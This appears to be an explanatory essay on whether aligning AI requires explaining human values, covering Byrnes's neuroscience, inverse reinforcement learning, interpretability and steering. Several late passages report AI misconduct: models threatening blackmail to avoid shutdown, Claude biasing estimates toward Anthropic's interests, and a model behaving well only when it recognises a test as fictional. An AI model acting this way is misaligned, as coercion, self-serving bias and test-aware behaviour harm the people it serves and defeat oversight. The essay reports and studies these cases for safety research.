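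Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is conjecture, and the third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title. He is very confident about the two subsystems, the detectors and the learned links, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know exactly which cells produce the other-person signal, though he suggests that experimenters could find the brain's face detector and follow its connections. Rats offer some support, since they free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that rats may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require his circuit.

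In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from 2025, Byrnes splits the circuit's output into sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation rewards. He uses the sympathy reward to analyse dehumanisation and compassion fatigue as well as kindness, so a developer who copied the whole circuit might also get traits she didn't want. These rewards alone also don't account for all the social behaviour he wants to explain. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that a wish for approval could keep people enforcing a norm but could hardly make them start, especially with a norm as harmless as one about clothes. Byrnes responded with a two-step account in which such patterns first arise from non-social causes.

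The largest gap, though, is between explaining these drives and using the explanation. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes reports that the neuroscience had been much easier for him than applying it to alignment, which felt like wading waist-deep through mud. He calls his two current alignment plans sketchy. His approach also depends on an expectation he states in the same review, that someone will reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which he considers different from and more powerful than language models. Nobody currently knows how that algorithm works. If language models become capable enough without it, it is much less clear where a compassion circuit would fit in them.

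Other researchers would start from evolutionary psychology, the study of why such drives were useful to our ancestors. It could supply part of the starting picture that Sarma and colleagues want to give an AI, for instance that people care about their children and want revenge on those who wrong them. One defender of the human example claims that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood our inborn rewards could have predicted these values and would have been right ever since.

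A contributor to the debate over shard theory would go further and recreate some of the conditions that made people trustworthy. The contributor suggests that people who care about nobody give themselves away in small things, even when they can guess that someone is judging their character, rather than behaving perfectly until betrayal would benefit them most. This may be because our ancestors spent a very long time judging others about as clever as themselves. Developers could try to set up a similar contest for AIs. The main weakness, which the contributor also identified, is that an AI much cleverer than its judges could fake everything.

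Turner is unimpressed by evolutionary explanations in general. Natural selection may explain why we have brains that produce empathy, but a developer needs to know how they produce it.

### Has psychology ever explained anything this way?

Turner and Pope want a step-by-step causal story of how a person comes to hold a value. One reader objected that he had never seen such a story for anything in human psychology, and asked for an example. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, comes close to agreeing. For Hommel, a mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. For example, you can explain how a car moves by describing how the engine turns fuel into motion, the transmission passes the motion on, and the wheels push against the road.

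Hommel finds that few theories in psychology or cognitive neuroscience do this. Many just categorize what they are supposed to explain. Researchers have said that some sights attract our attention because they are "salient", but salience only means the power to attract attention. Others have attributed our ability to guess what someone else believes to the right temporoparietal junction because this brain region is active when we do so, without saying what it does. If a psychologist says that a man returns lost wallets because he has a strong moral identity, a developer should ask whether "strong moral identity" is just another name for his honesty.

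Hommel does think a few theories come closer. One, which he helped to develop, is a general account of perception and action that explains, among other things, why people press a left-hand key faster when the signal appears on the left. His colleagues have built a computer model of it that develops the necessary representations through experience. So the objection is too strong if "anything" is meant literally, though explaining key presses is still far from explaining why someone refuses a bribe.

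Turner replies to such doubts that human values have a causal explanation even if nobody has found it, and that hardly anyone has looked for it with alignment in mind. He would return to the problem with each new insight from machine learning, because some of what he once thought was hopelessly messy in human values now looks to him more like the product of fairly simple learning. However, psychologists have been interested in motivation for well over a century and still have not found the explanation. Byrnes's sketch is a better reply because it describes parts, operations and an organisation, and leads to predictions that someone could check in the brain. It shows that we can state a mechanistic theory of compassion, although we do not yet know whether this one is true.

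### From explaining people to improving on them

A developer with a complete explanation of human values might still not know how to give an AI better ones. People are often selfish and sometimes cruel, and the same learning process presumably produces those traits too. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a related proposal, drew a version of this objection. Its proposer wants to find out why we trust some people, because plans to keep humans in charge of AI tend to rely on that trust without an explanation for it. A critic answered that nobody would put children or chimpanzees in charge of an AI. He thought the gap between them and trustworthy adults was massive, so most of what makes an adult trustworthy must come later than instinct and early learning.

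Turner replies that he wants to understand how values form well enough to control the process, not to copy people. He could then build an AI that makes diamonds, and adjust the process to get one that presses green buttons instead. Someone with that much control could aim for better values than the average person's.

An example from Byrnes shows what such an adjustment might look like. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or talking in the distance, but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is active mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up caring a lot about admiration and less about how people are doing when she is not involved. If the circuit reacted more to people who were paying her no attention, she would lean towards compassion instead. If Byrnes is right, a designer could in principle choose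 that setting for an AI and make it less eager for praise than most people are.

This answers the claim that studying people could only give us more of the same. It does not help a developer today, because nobody has confirmed that the circuit exists, and Byrnes himself found the step from brain to machine much harder than the neuroscience. Even if that step succeeded, the sceptics' worry about human limits would remain. Adults cannot rewrite their own minds or become much cleverer, and even if we understood how Maya came to care about Leo, we would not know whether she would still care after doing both.

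## The case that values can be learned without a theory of the mind

A developer who cannot explain how Maya came to care about Leo may still be able to find out what people like Maya care about. Children learn grammar without a theory of it. A four-year-old puts the words of a new sentence in the right order years before anyone tells her what a verb is, and linguists still argue about the rules she is following. Language models also write grammatical English, although no programmer gave them its rules. Some researchers expect an AI to learn values similarly, from people's choices, ratings and writing. If that works, the developer does not need the causal knowledge that the sceptics demand.

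Grammar is an easy case, though, because what fluent speakers regularly say more or less determines what is grammatical. A system that predicts their sentences well has therefore learned the grammar. Values are harder to infer from behaviour because people can regularly act against them. A man who reads his phone in bed until two every morning may badly want to sleep. An AI that learns from his behaviour has to work out which of his acts serve what he wants and which are mistakes.

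### Working back from choices to wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for learning values from behaviour. It starts with the behaviour of someone who is good at a task and looks for a reward function on which that behaviour would score well, so a developer does not have to supply one. The machine can then pursue the same reward in situations where it has never seen that person act.

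*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that perform well. They chose to infer an expert's reward function rather than copy the expert's actions directly, because they thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly. A machine that has inferred that a driver wants to arrive soon and hit nothing can work out how to steer on a road she never drove, while one that has only copied her steering has little to guide it there. Engineers have since used the method to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

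Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Many later versions of their method allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that a person chooses each act with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the act's value to her. Suppose cake is worth 2 to her and fruit is worth 1. She then picks cake with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. The machine runs this calculation backwards. If she picks cake 73% of the time, it infers that she values cake one unit more than fruit.

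This accounts for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that assumes he is noisily rational cannot tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong mistake can be worse. If the machine thinks he overvalues short-term pleasures, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

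### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the machine cannot solve this problem from behaviour alone. They represent a person's behaviour as a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. Her reward function R scores each act in each situation between −1 and 1, and her planner p, which includes her biases, turns any reward function into a policy. p and R together explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

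Take a dieter at an office party who can either eat a slice of cake or refuse it. She eats it. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | Predicted act | How an AI would serve this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Eats | Bring her more cake |
| Perverse: picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Eats | Keep cake away from her |
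| Indifferent: eats whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Eats | Anything would do |

Her colleagues would probably prefer a fourth explanation, which predicts the same act. In this one, refusing has the higher reward, but she has trouble resisting food in front of her.

More observation does not narrow the choice. Even if the machine could predict what she will do in any situation, all three explanations would still fit. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, the perverse version reverses the signs, and the indifferent version has a planner that produces her behaviour regardless of the reward. In fact, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result,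 after earlier theorems showing that no optimisation method beats the others without assumptions about the problem.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes neither a rational person's behaviour nor her ranking of outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the machine has observed a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain because the person may not be rational.

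They measure the possible damage as regret, the difference between what a person would have gained under the best policy for her true reward function and what she gains under the policy the AI follows. Suppose the AI must either serve the dieter cake or take it away, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong choice costs her 2, which is the most she could lose. If the AI tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If σ is any policy the AI might follow, then

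max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as possible. This is a worst case, and an AI would not usually do so badly. But it means that an AI cannot make up for not knowing a person's reward function by being careful, because no policy is safe under every reward function the person might have.

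### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that choosing the simplest theory does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation of the dieter's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, since applying p to R gives π. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the three odd ones come close to this minimum. A programmer who already has code for what she does needs only another line or two to say that she wants exactly this, or that she wants nothing. The sensible explanation seems to need much more, because it has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's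 social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include figures for each product and person.

Ruling out the three odd explanations by hand would not be enough, because both halves of the sensible one can be reversed, so that the dieter wants the opposite of what we think and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann tried counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this did not remove the problem.

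Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the odd explanations are among the simplest. But they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, partly because people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. A critic replied that the same reasoning would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but an empty universe with a single law listing everything that happens would also fit the events. The shortest program for human behaviour might compute it from what people want, much as the shortest program for the motion of the planets computes it from gravity.

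The critic may be right about the indifferent planner, but the reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. Its two minus signs cancel out, so a physicist who wants predictions can ignore them, but a developer takes R out of the pair and gives it to an AI to maximise, where a wrong sign would be disastrous.

### What behaviour leaves out

People learn what others want all the time, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. The theorem does not rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that people seldom aim for the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish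 how they ought to be without some further premise. They suggest looking for a small set of normative assumptions and learning the rest from data.

Information from inside a mind might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see which calculation led to the call. But the reader would have to know what each variable stood for, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. Byrnes once asked Armstrong online whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless someone also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences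 and biases off the model. If he is right, a developer would still need a normative assumption even if neuroscience were complete.

### Getting the assumptions from psychology or data

A developer could take some of these assumptions from psychology. For example, if she knows that dieters tend to overestimate their willpower, she can build this into the planner. A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality*. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward she prefers, which shows an observer which one it is.

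If the psychology is wrong, however, the inferred values can be very wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical work showing that assuming an incorrect planner almost always leads to an incorrect reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the planner can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. A developer therefore cannot assume that a roughly correct psychology will produce roughly correct values, although these results concern what can happen, and people evidently understand one another with a rough idea of how others think.

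Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Because of the theorem, they still had to make other assumptions. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. One also assumed that she is close to rational, and the other that researchers know what she wants in some tasks and can see there how she goes wrong. They tested both on simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some could plan only a few steps ahead. Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong kind of planning, but the neural network planned so inexactly that its errors far outweighed this benefit. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning from data and building in known biases.

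Schwarzer and colleagues did much better on the same test by leaving the planner out. They trained a network on examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards, and it learned to predict the rewards behind new behaviour directly. It came close to a perfect score with every kind of biased agent. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm reached towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. Such an arm resembles the perverse planner who eats cake because she dislikes it. The network could still learn from the labels how the behaviour related to the goal.

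Those labels came from a simulator in which the experimenters had set the goals. A developer cannot look up what a dieter really wants, so someone would have to judge it in many cases, and these judgements would be normative assumptions in the form of data. The method also works only if new behaviour is the same kind as the behaviour in training. When the labelled examples did not cover everything a robot might do, the system sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without reaching the goal.

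People also change. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods for modelling people's errors treat their habits as fixed. The paper tries to infer what someone wants while she is still learning how to get it. Behaviour also depends on beliefs. The dieter may have eaten the cake because she thought it was sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in new conditions when its behaviour only partly reveals what it believes about the world.

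### Getting the assumptions from text and ratings

Text may be a better source, because people often write about one another's mistakes. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of opinions about who was weak, who was foolish and who got what they really wanted. If the dieter writes in her diary that she wishes she had refused the cake, the entry is evidence that years of watching her at parties might not provide. People also write about ideals they fail to live up to, so their writing may reflect their values more closely than their behavior does.

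Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. A diarist might write that she regrets only the things she is glad to have done. To learn from the diary, a developer has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. But that is a much smaller assumption than a theory of human motivation, and people make it in ordinary conversation. So there is good reason to think that an AI could learn a lot about human values before anyone can explain where those values come from.

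A developer would still have to decide whose opinions to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem. Some changed their minds when a researcher argued with them. Even the order of the questions in a survey can affect what people say they value. A system trained on a large amount of text will learn many standards for what counts as a mistake, including some based on people's false explanations of their own choices.

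People can rate an AI's behavior without putting their values into words. The writer Brian Christian hoped that what had worked for backflips might also work for ideas as vague as kindness. In 2022, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* questioned this, because ethical ideas depend so much on context. For instance, we want an AI to be truthful, but perhaps not when the truth would invade someone's privacy or put them in danger. Raters can judge such cases one by one without agreeing on a rule. However, a rating is also a choice, and it is as ambiguous as the dieter's. A rater who also explains her choice in writing gives the developer more information.

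### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An AI could learn what people value without caring about it. A good con man knows what his victims love and fear. The model that resorted to blackmail in the tests by Kutasov and colleagues had presumably been trained on plenty of text that condemns blackmail. So even if an AI learns people's values well, developers must also train it to act on them.

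An AI that does act on a person's inferred wishes may cause a different problem. Suppose it has correctly inferred that the dieter wants to lose weight. Since she often acts against this wish, the AI could serve it better by making her decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in their framework, a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. It might also manipulate her into wanting something easier to supply. They note that their framework does not yet include self-determination, which most people would want an AI to respect even when they are making a mistake.

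Learned moral judgements also inherit human limits. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a calculation with limited resources. Its breadth b is the number of people or groups that someone considers separately, plus the number of relationships between them. Its depth H is the number of steps ahead that she considers. In the basic model, the resources required are αb + βbHᵏ, where α and β are positive constants and k is at least 1. If k is 1 and the limit on resources is high, someone who doubles the breadth of her reasoning must roughly halve its depth.

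In one example, a moderator has to deal with two extremists in an online group, where a well-connected user links them to two moderates. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. If he looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better, with a score of −0.09 against −0.30, because it stops extreme views from spreading. But the connector's resentment gradually affects everyone, so if he looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning only the extremists is better, with −0.58 against −0.72. A moderator who lumps all three together as troublemakers cannot choose that option, however far ahead he looks.

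An AI that learned from the judgements of short-sighted moderators would probably sanction the connector too. Kanwal and colleagues would prefer to build systems whose moral reasoning expands with their computing power. But they invented the example, including its numbers, and they assume that the true measure of welfare is already known. A developer still trying to find out what people value has no such measure. She might do better by asking people to judge the state of the group after ten steps instead of the sanction itself, but she would still depend on human judgement of which outcome was good.

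### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers collect the wrong kind of information. A list of preferences can record that a woman puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. It records choices driven by love, fashion and addiction in the same way. Some economists therefore exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or try to work out what someone would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone don't determine which conditions to exclude or how much information is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann identify much the same gap, which they would fill with normative assumptions.

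Edelman and colleagues also criticize written principles. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether the AI should give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. People also tend to use slogans when they write down their values. Someone who writes "family values" may have a considered view about how children should grow up, or may only be showing which side she is on. The criticism applies less to a longer text that gives its reasons.

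The proposed replacement is a "thick" model of value, which sets out what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which ones to hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview has them reflect on what they would attend to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate might agree about some of this, whereas if they were asked for their preferences, they might divide over whether to recommend an abortion, or answer with a slogan such as "pro-life".

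This approach still requires a theory of some kind. Edelman and colleagues argue that even collecting preferences requires one, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. An interviewer who wants to find out whether someone values integrity might ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure, but he needs some idea of what integrity is to think of that question. This is a theory of what values are, though, and someone could have it without knowing how the brain produces them. The approach is also far from ready for use. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

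## The case for studying the AI's own mind instead

Some researchers think human psychology is much less important here because a developer can look inside an AI, which nobody can do with the dieter to find out whether she wanted the cake. Instead of asking how people become honest and hoping that an AI will turn out the same way, the developer could examine the AI itself, change whatever she doesn't like, and examine it again.

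Nora Belrose, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, made a similar argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They start with the limited tools parents have. Parents can set an example, praise and punish, all of which rely on drives the child already has. Belrose and Pope think these methods work strikingly well, since most people take on the values of their culture. But parents can only influence the brain's learning process from outside, and a child may do the opposite of what they want just to rebel.

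A developer can read and change every weight in an AI's neural network. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If she can score the AI's behaviour, an algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to raise the score. She also chooses everything the AI takes in during training. She can save a copy of the AI before an experiment, then repeat the experiment on that copy with one detail changed. The copy has no memory of the first experiment.

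In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described what such repetition can reveal. His team asked Claude how likely it was that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A psychologist could hardly ask one financial adviser the same question three times, because the adviser would remember it. She would have to compare groups of advisers, and she would need many of them to be sure that mentioning the investment caused the difference.

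Belrose and Pope also expect training to remove hidden plans. If an AI were secretly plotting to kill its developers, the parts of the network that sustained the plot would not improve its score, so the training algorithm would tend to dismantle and repurpose them. Belrose and Pope think each generation of controllable AIs could help control the next, up to very high levels of capability, and they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%.

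### What a neuroscientist can measure

The human brain is much harder to observe. The scanners psychologists mostly use track changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind neural activity, and each point in the image averages over a huge number of neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons, but surgeons implant them in people's brains only for medical reasons, and the electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's billions of neurons.

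As Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, different moral concerns activate overlapping parts of the human brain, but statistical analysis of brain scans can still tell the patterns of activity apart. This gives a neuroscientist some evidence that a volunteer's brain treats cruelty and disloyalty differently. But she cannot strengthen only the pattern for disloyalty to see whether he then judges a traitor more harshly.

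Steven Byrnes accepts this contrast, though he disagrees with Belrose and Pope about most of what follows from it. He points out that even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time, and that nobody could run a training algorithm on its whole brain.

### Access is not understanding

In his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes imagines a language model that always answers a certain prompt with "apple". If you ask why it doesn't answer "banana", he thinks it might take him decades of work to give you a satisfying answer, even though he can inspect every weight. Engineers rarely have this much trouble explaining other machines. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low, its designers can probably explain why fairly quickly. Byrnes thinks plant breeding is a closer comparison.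 Someone who breeds a cabbage to need less water may notice that its stalks are a strange colour and have no idea why.

One reader, Kaj Sotala, thought decades was too pessimistic and expected a fairly rigorous theory within ten years. But Belrose and Pope's argument holds even if Byrnes is right, because it relies more on control than on explanation. A breeder who can't explain how a cabbage grows its stalks can still get the stalks she wants by growing a thousand cabbages and keeping the best.

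Byrnes also questions whether control over an AI would last. The weights of a current language model stay the same while people use it, but Byrnes expects future AIs to work more like brains, which change as they think. Even reading a newspaper would change such an AI, so it would no longer be quite the system its developer had tested. Controlling what it reads would also achieve less, because it could work things out by itself, as a person can make progress on string theory while staring into space. It might also keep hidden plans, since people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it. Byrnes guesses that this is because the brain edits desires by a much cruder method than the algorithm that trains language models.

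Belrose answered that the argument covers a very wide range of AIs, as long as developers adjust the network directly and don't rely only on rewards and punishments. If an AI keeps learning, developers can test the effects by letting it learn for a while in different surroundings and seeing how it changes. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state. Belrose accepted that such systems are less stable, but instability also makes an AI less competent. A critic would have to show that instability damages the AI's values more than its abilities, and in a way that nobody would notice during testing.

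Sotala added that if someone had observed him for a year with direct access to his mind, reading a newspaper would not make their predictions about him worthless. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would usually do no harm, but said a better comparison was how a person's values change over years. He imagined a world in which employers can clone any adult. They wouldn't find anyone who was already an expert in, say, rural Florida's zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparation, so they would clone someone bright and conscientious and let each clone learn on the job. After a few years the clones would have had very different experiences, and nobody could have tested them beforehand in most of those situations.

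Belrose seems right that continual learning does not make experiments useless, and a developer who can run many copies of an AI in many settings will learn a good deal about how they drift. But the developer can test only the settings she thinks of, and only for as long as she can wait. The more varied and open-ended the AI's work, the more she needs to know why it behaves well, since that would help her predict what it will do in a job she never tested it on.

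The alignment researcher Sam Marks agreed with Belrose and Pope about the advantages of access but worried about what the score rewards, a problem even for an AI that learns nothing after its release. Suppose that users press a thumbs-up button whenever the AI makes them happy. As long as button presses and happiness always go together, an AI that cares about the button and an AI that cares about people will get the same score. The score then gives the training algorithm no basis for choosing between them, even though the algorithm can change every weight. A developer who wants to tell the two AIs apart before they start to behave differently has to find out what the weights are doing.

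### How to find flattery in a list of numbers

The numbers inside a neural network, like the parts of poker-playing Alice's brain, come without labels. Researchers can label some of them fairly simply by comparing the network's activations when a trait is present with those when it is absent.

Suppose a network has only two activations, and a developer wants to know how it represents flattery. She records the activations during two flattering answers, (4, 6) and (6, 8), and during two plain ones, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The average is (5, 7) for the flattering answers and (2, 3) for the plain ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which is the direction for flattery.

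She can use this direction to monitor the network. If she multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 4 and adds the results, an average plain answer scores 18 and an average flattering one 43. A new answer with activations of (5, 5) scores 35, so she might check it for flattery. She can also use the direction to change what the network does, which researchers call steering. If h stands for the current activations, v for the direction and α for how hard she pushes, she replaces h with

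h′ = h + αv.

With α = 1, the average plain answer moves from (2, 3) to (5, 7), where the flattering answers were. The later stages of the network use the altered numbers, so the output should be more flattering. A negative α should make it less flattering. Real networks have many stages, called layers, with thousands of activations in each, but the arithmetic is the same.

The method finds whatever differs between the two sets of answers, which may not be what the developer intended. If her flattering answers were also longer, the direction would partly represent length. She needs well-matched examples, and has to check that pushing along the direction changes flattery and little else.

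In 2025, Runjin Chen, Owain Evans and colleagues applied this method to character traits such as sycophancy and malice, and called the directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure can extract a direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the trait while the model is in use, or counteract it if further training has accidentally brought it out. Later researchers extracted ten such directions, one for each end of each of the five scales personality psychologists use, and found they could combine them to adjust several traits at once.

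Evans compares a persona vector to a dial. It gives a developer some control over malicious behaviour but doesn't reveal the model's whole conception of evil. The method also finds only traits that somebody has thought to describe. Still, a developer can turn a trait down and learn from what changes, which a parent can't do with a child's spite.

### Moral concerns inside fourteen models

Yu and colleagues used the same subtraction to look for morality. They took their categories from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They prepared about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus a comparison set about breaches of mere convention. They then computed a direction for each concern in 14 language models. Seven had only learned to predict text, and the other seven were post-trained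 versions of the same networks.

To check that the directions had picked up more than the style of the scenarios, the researchers ran Reddit posts through the models. People had already labelled the posts by moral concern, but the researchers did not give the models the labels. In all seven text-prediction models, posts labelled with a concern tended to score higher along its direction. So a network can learn to distinguish these concerns just by predicting text, before anyone trains it to behave well. The separation was modest, though. For every model and concern, a relevant post outscored a comparison post at least about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

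Post-training changed this structure but did not create it, and its effects varied by model. It made care stand out more in the smaller Llama model and sanctity in the Mistral model, but it made all five less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about morality. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, both upwards and downwards. Steering also changed answers about general values and politics as moral psychology would predict. The researchers also used a tool that splits activations into finer parts, and found that some models represent physical suffering separately from emotional distress. Steering with a few of these parts usually worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction.

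Changing these directions changes what the model says about right and wrong, so they are more than a passive record of what it has read. But good answers on a questionnaire don't guarantee good behaviour. A dishonest person could give them too, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps between the principles that models endorse and their judgements of particular cases.

They also suggest that their results favour theories in which human morality has several parts over theories that reduce it to harm. That inference seems weaker. People write about loyalty and purity as separate topics, so a network that learned from their writing would probably separate them too, whether or not people's moral judgements ultimately come down to harm.

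### Words that a model does not say

A developer has to choose a trait before she can look for its direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this choice. The researchers looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

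To find these patterns, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the last layer, from which the model's next word can be read off. If raising a number by 0.1 raises another by 0.2, for instance, the effect is 2. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages of text:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer).

J is an average of what mathematicians call Jacobians, so Gurnee and colleagues named their method the Jacobian lens. A pattern may lead to a word in one passage by accident, but after averaging, only a pattern that tends to produce the word across many passages will stand out. The lens can be applied to a model's activations at any moment to give a list of words, ranked by how strongly the activations dispose the model to say them.

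These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through its processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes similar tests with countries. Swapping "France" for "China" in four questions changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. This partly answers Byrnes's question about the apple, because researchers can now sometimes identify why a model gave one answer and not another, and confirm it by changing the pattern responsible.

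The patterns that the lens finds are only a small part of what goes on in the network. In one experiment, Claude had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations that represent each sport, animal or country into the part that the lens picks up and the rest. The lens part typically made up 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for that of another item brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. When they suppressed the lens patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its ability to reason in several steps almost disappeared.

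This resembles an influential theory of the human brain, in which most processing is unconscious and a small "global workspace" makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. But the brain sustains its workspace, which holds images and sounds as well as words, by sending signals around in loops, while Claude's consists almost entirely of words and develops in a single pass through the network. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has any experiences. The comparison is most useful for showing a difference in method. Neuroscientists have spent decades inferring the workspace from brain scans and people's reports, and they cannot directly replace a volunteer's thought of soccer with one of rugby, as researchers can with Claude.

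### Catching a model out

Anthropic also used the lens to check how models behave when something is at stake. In one fictional test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

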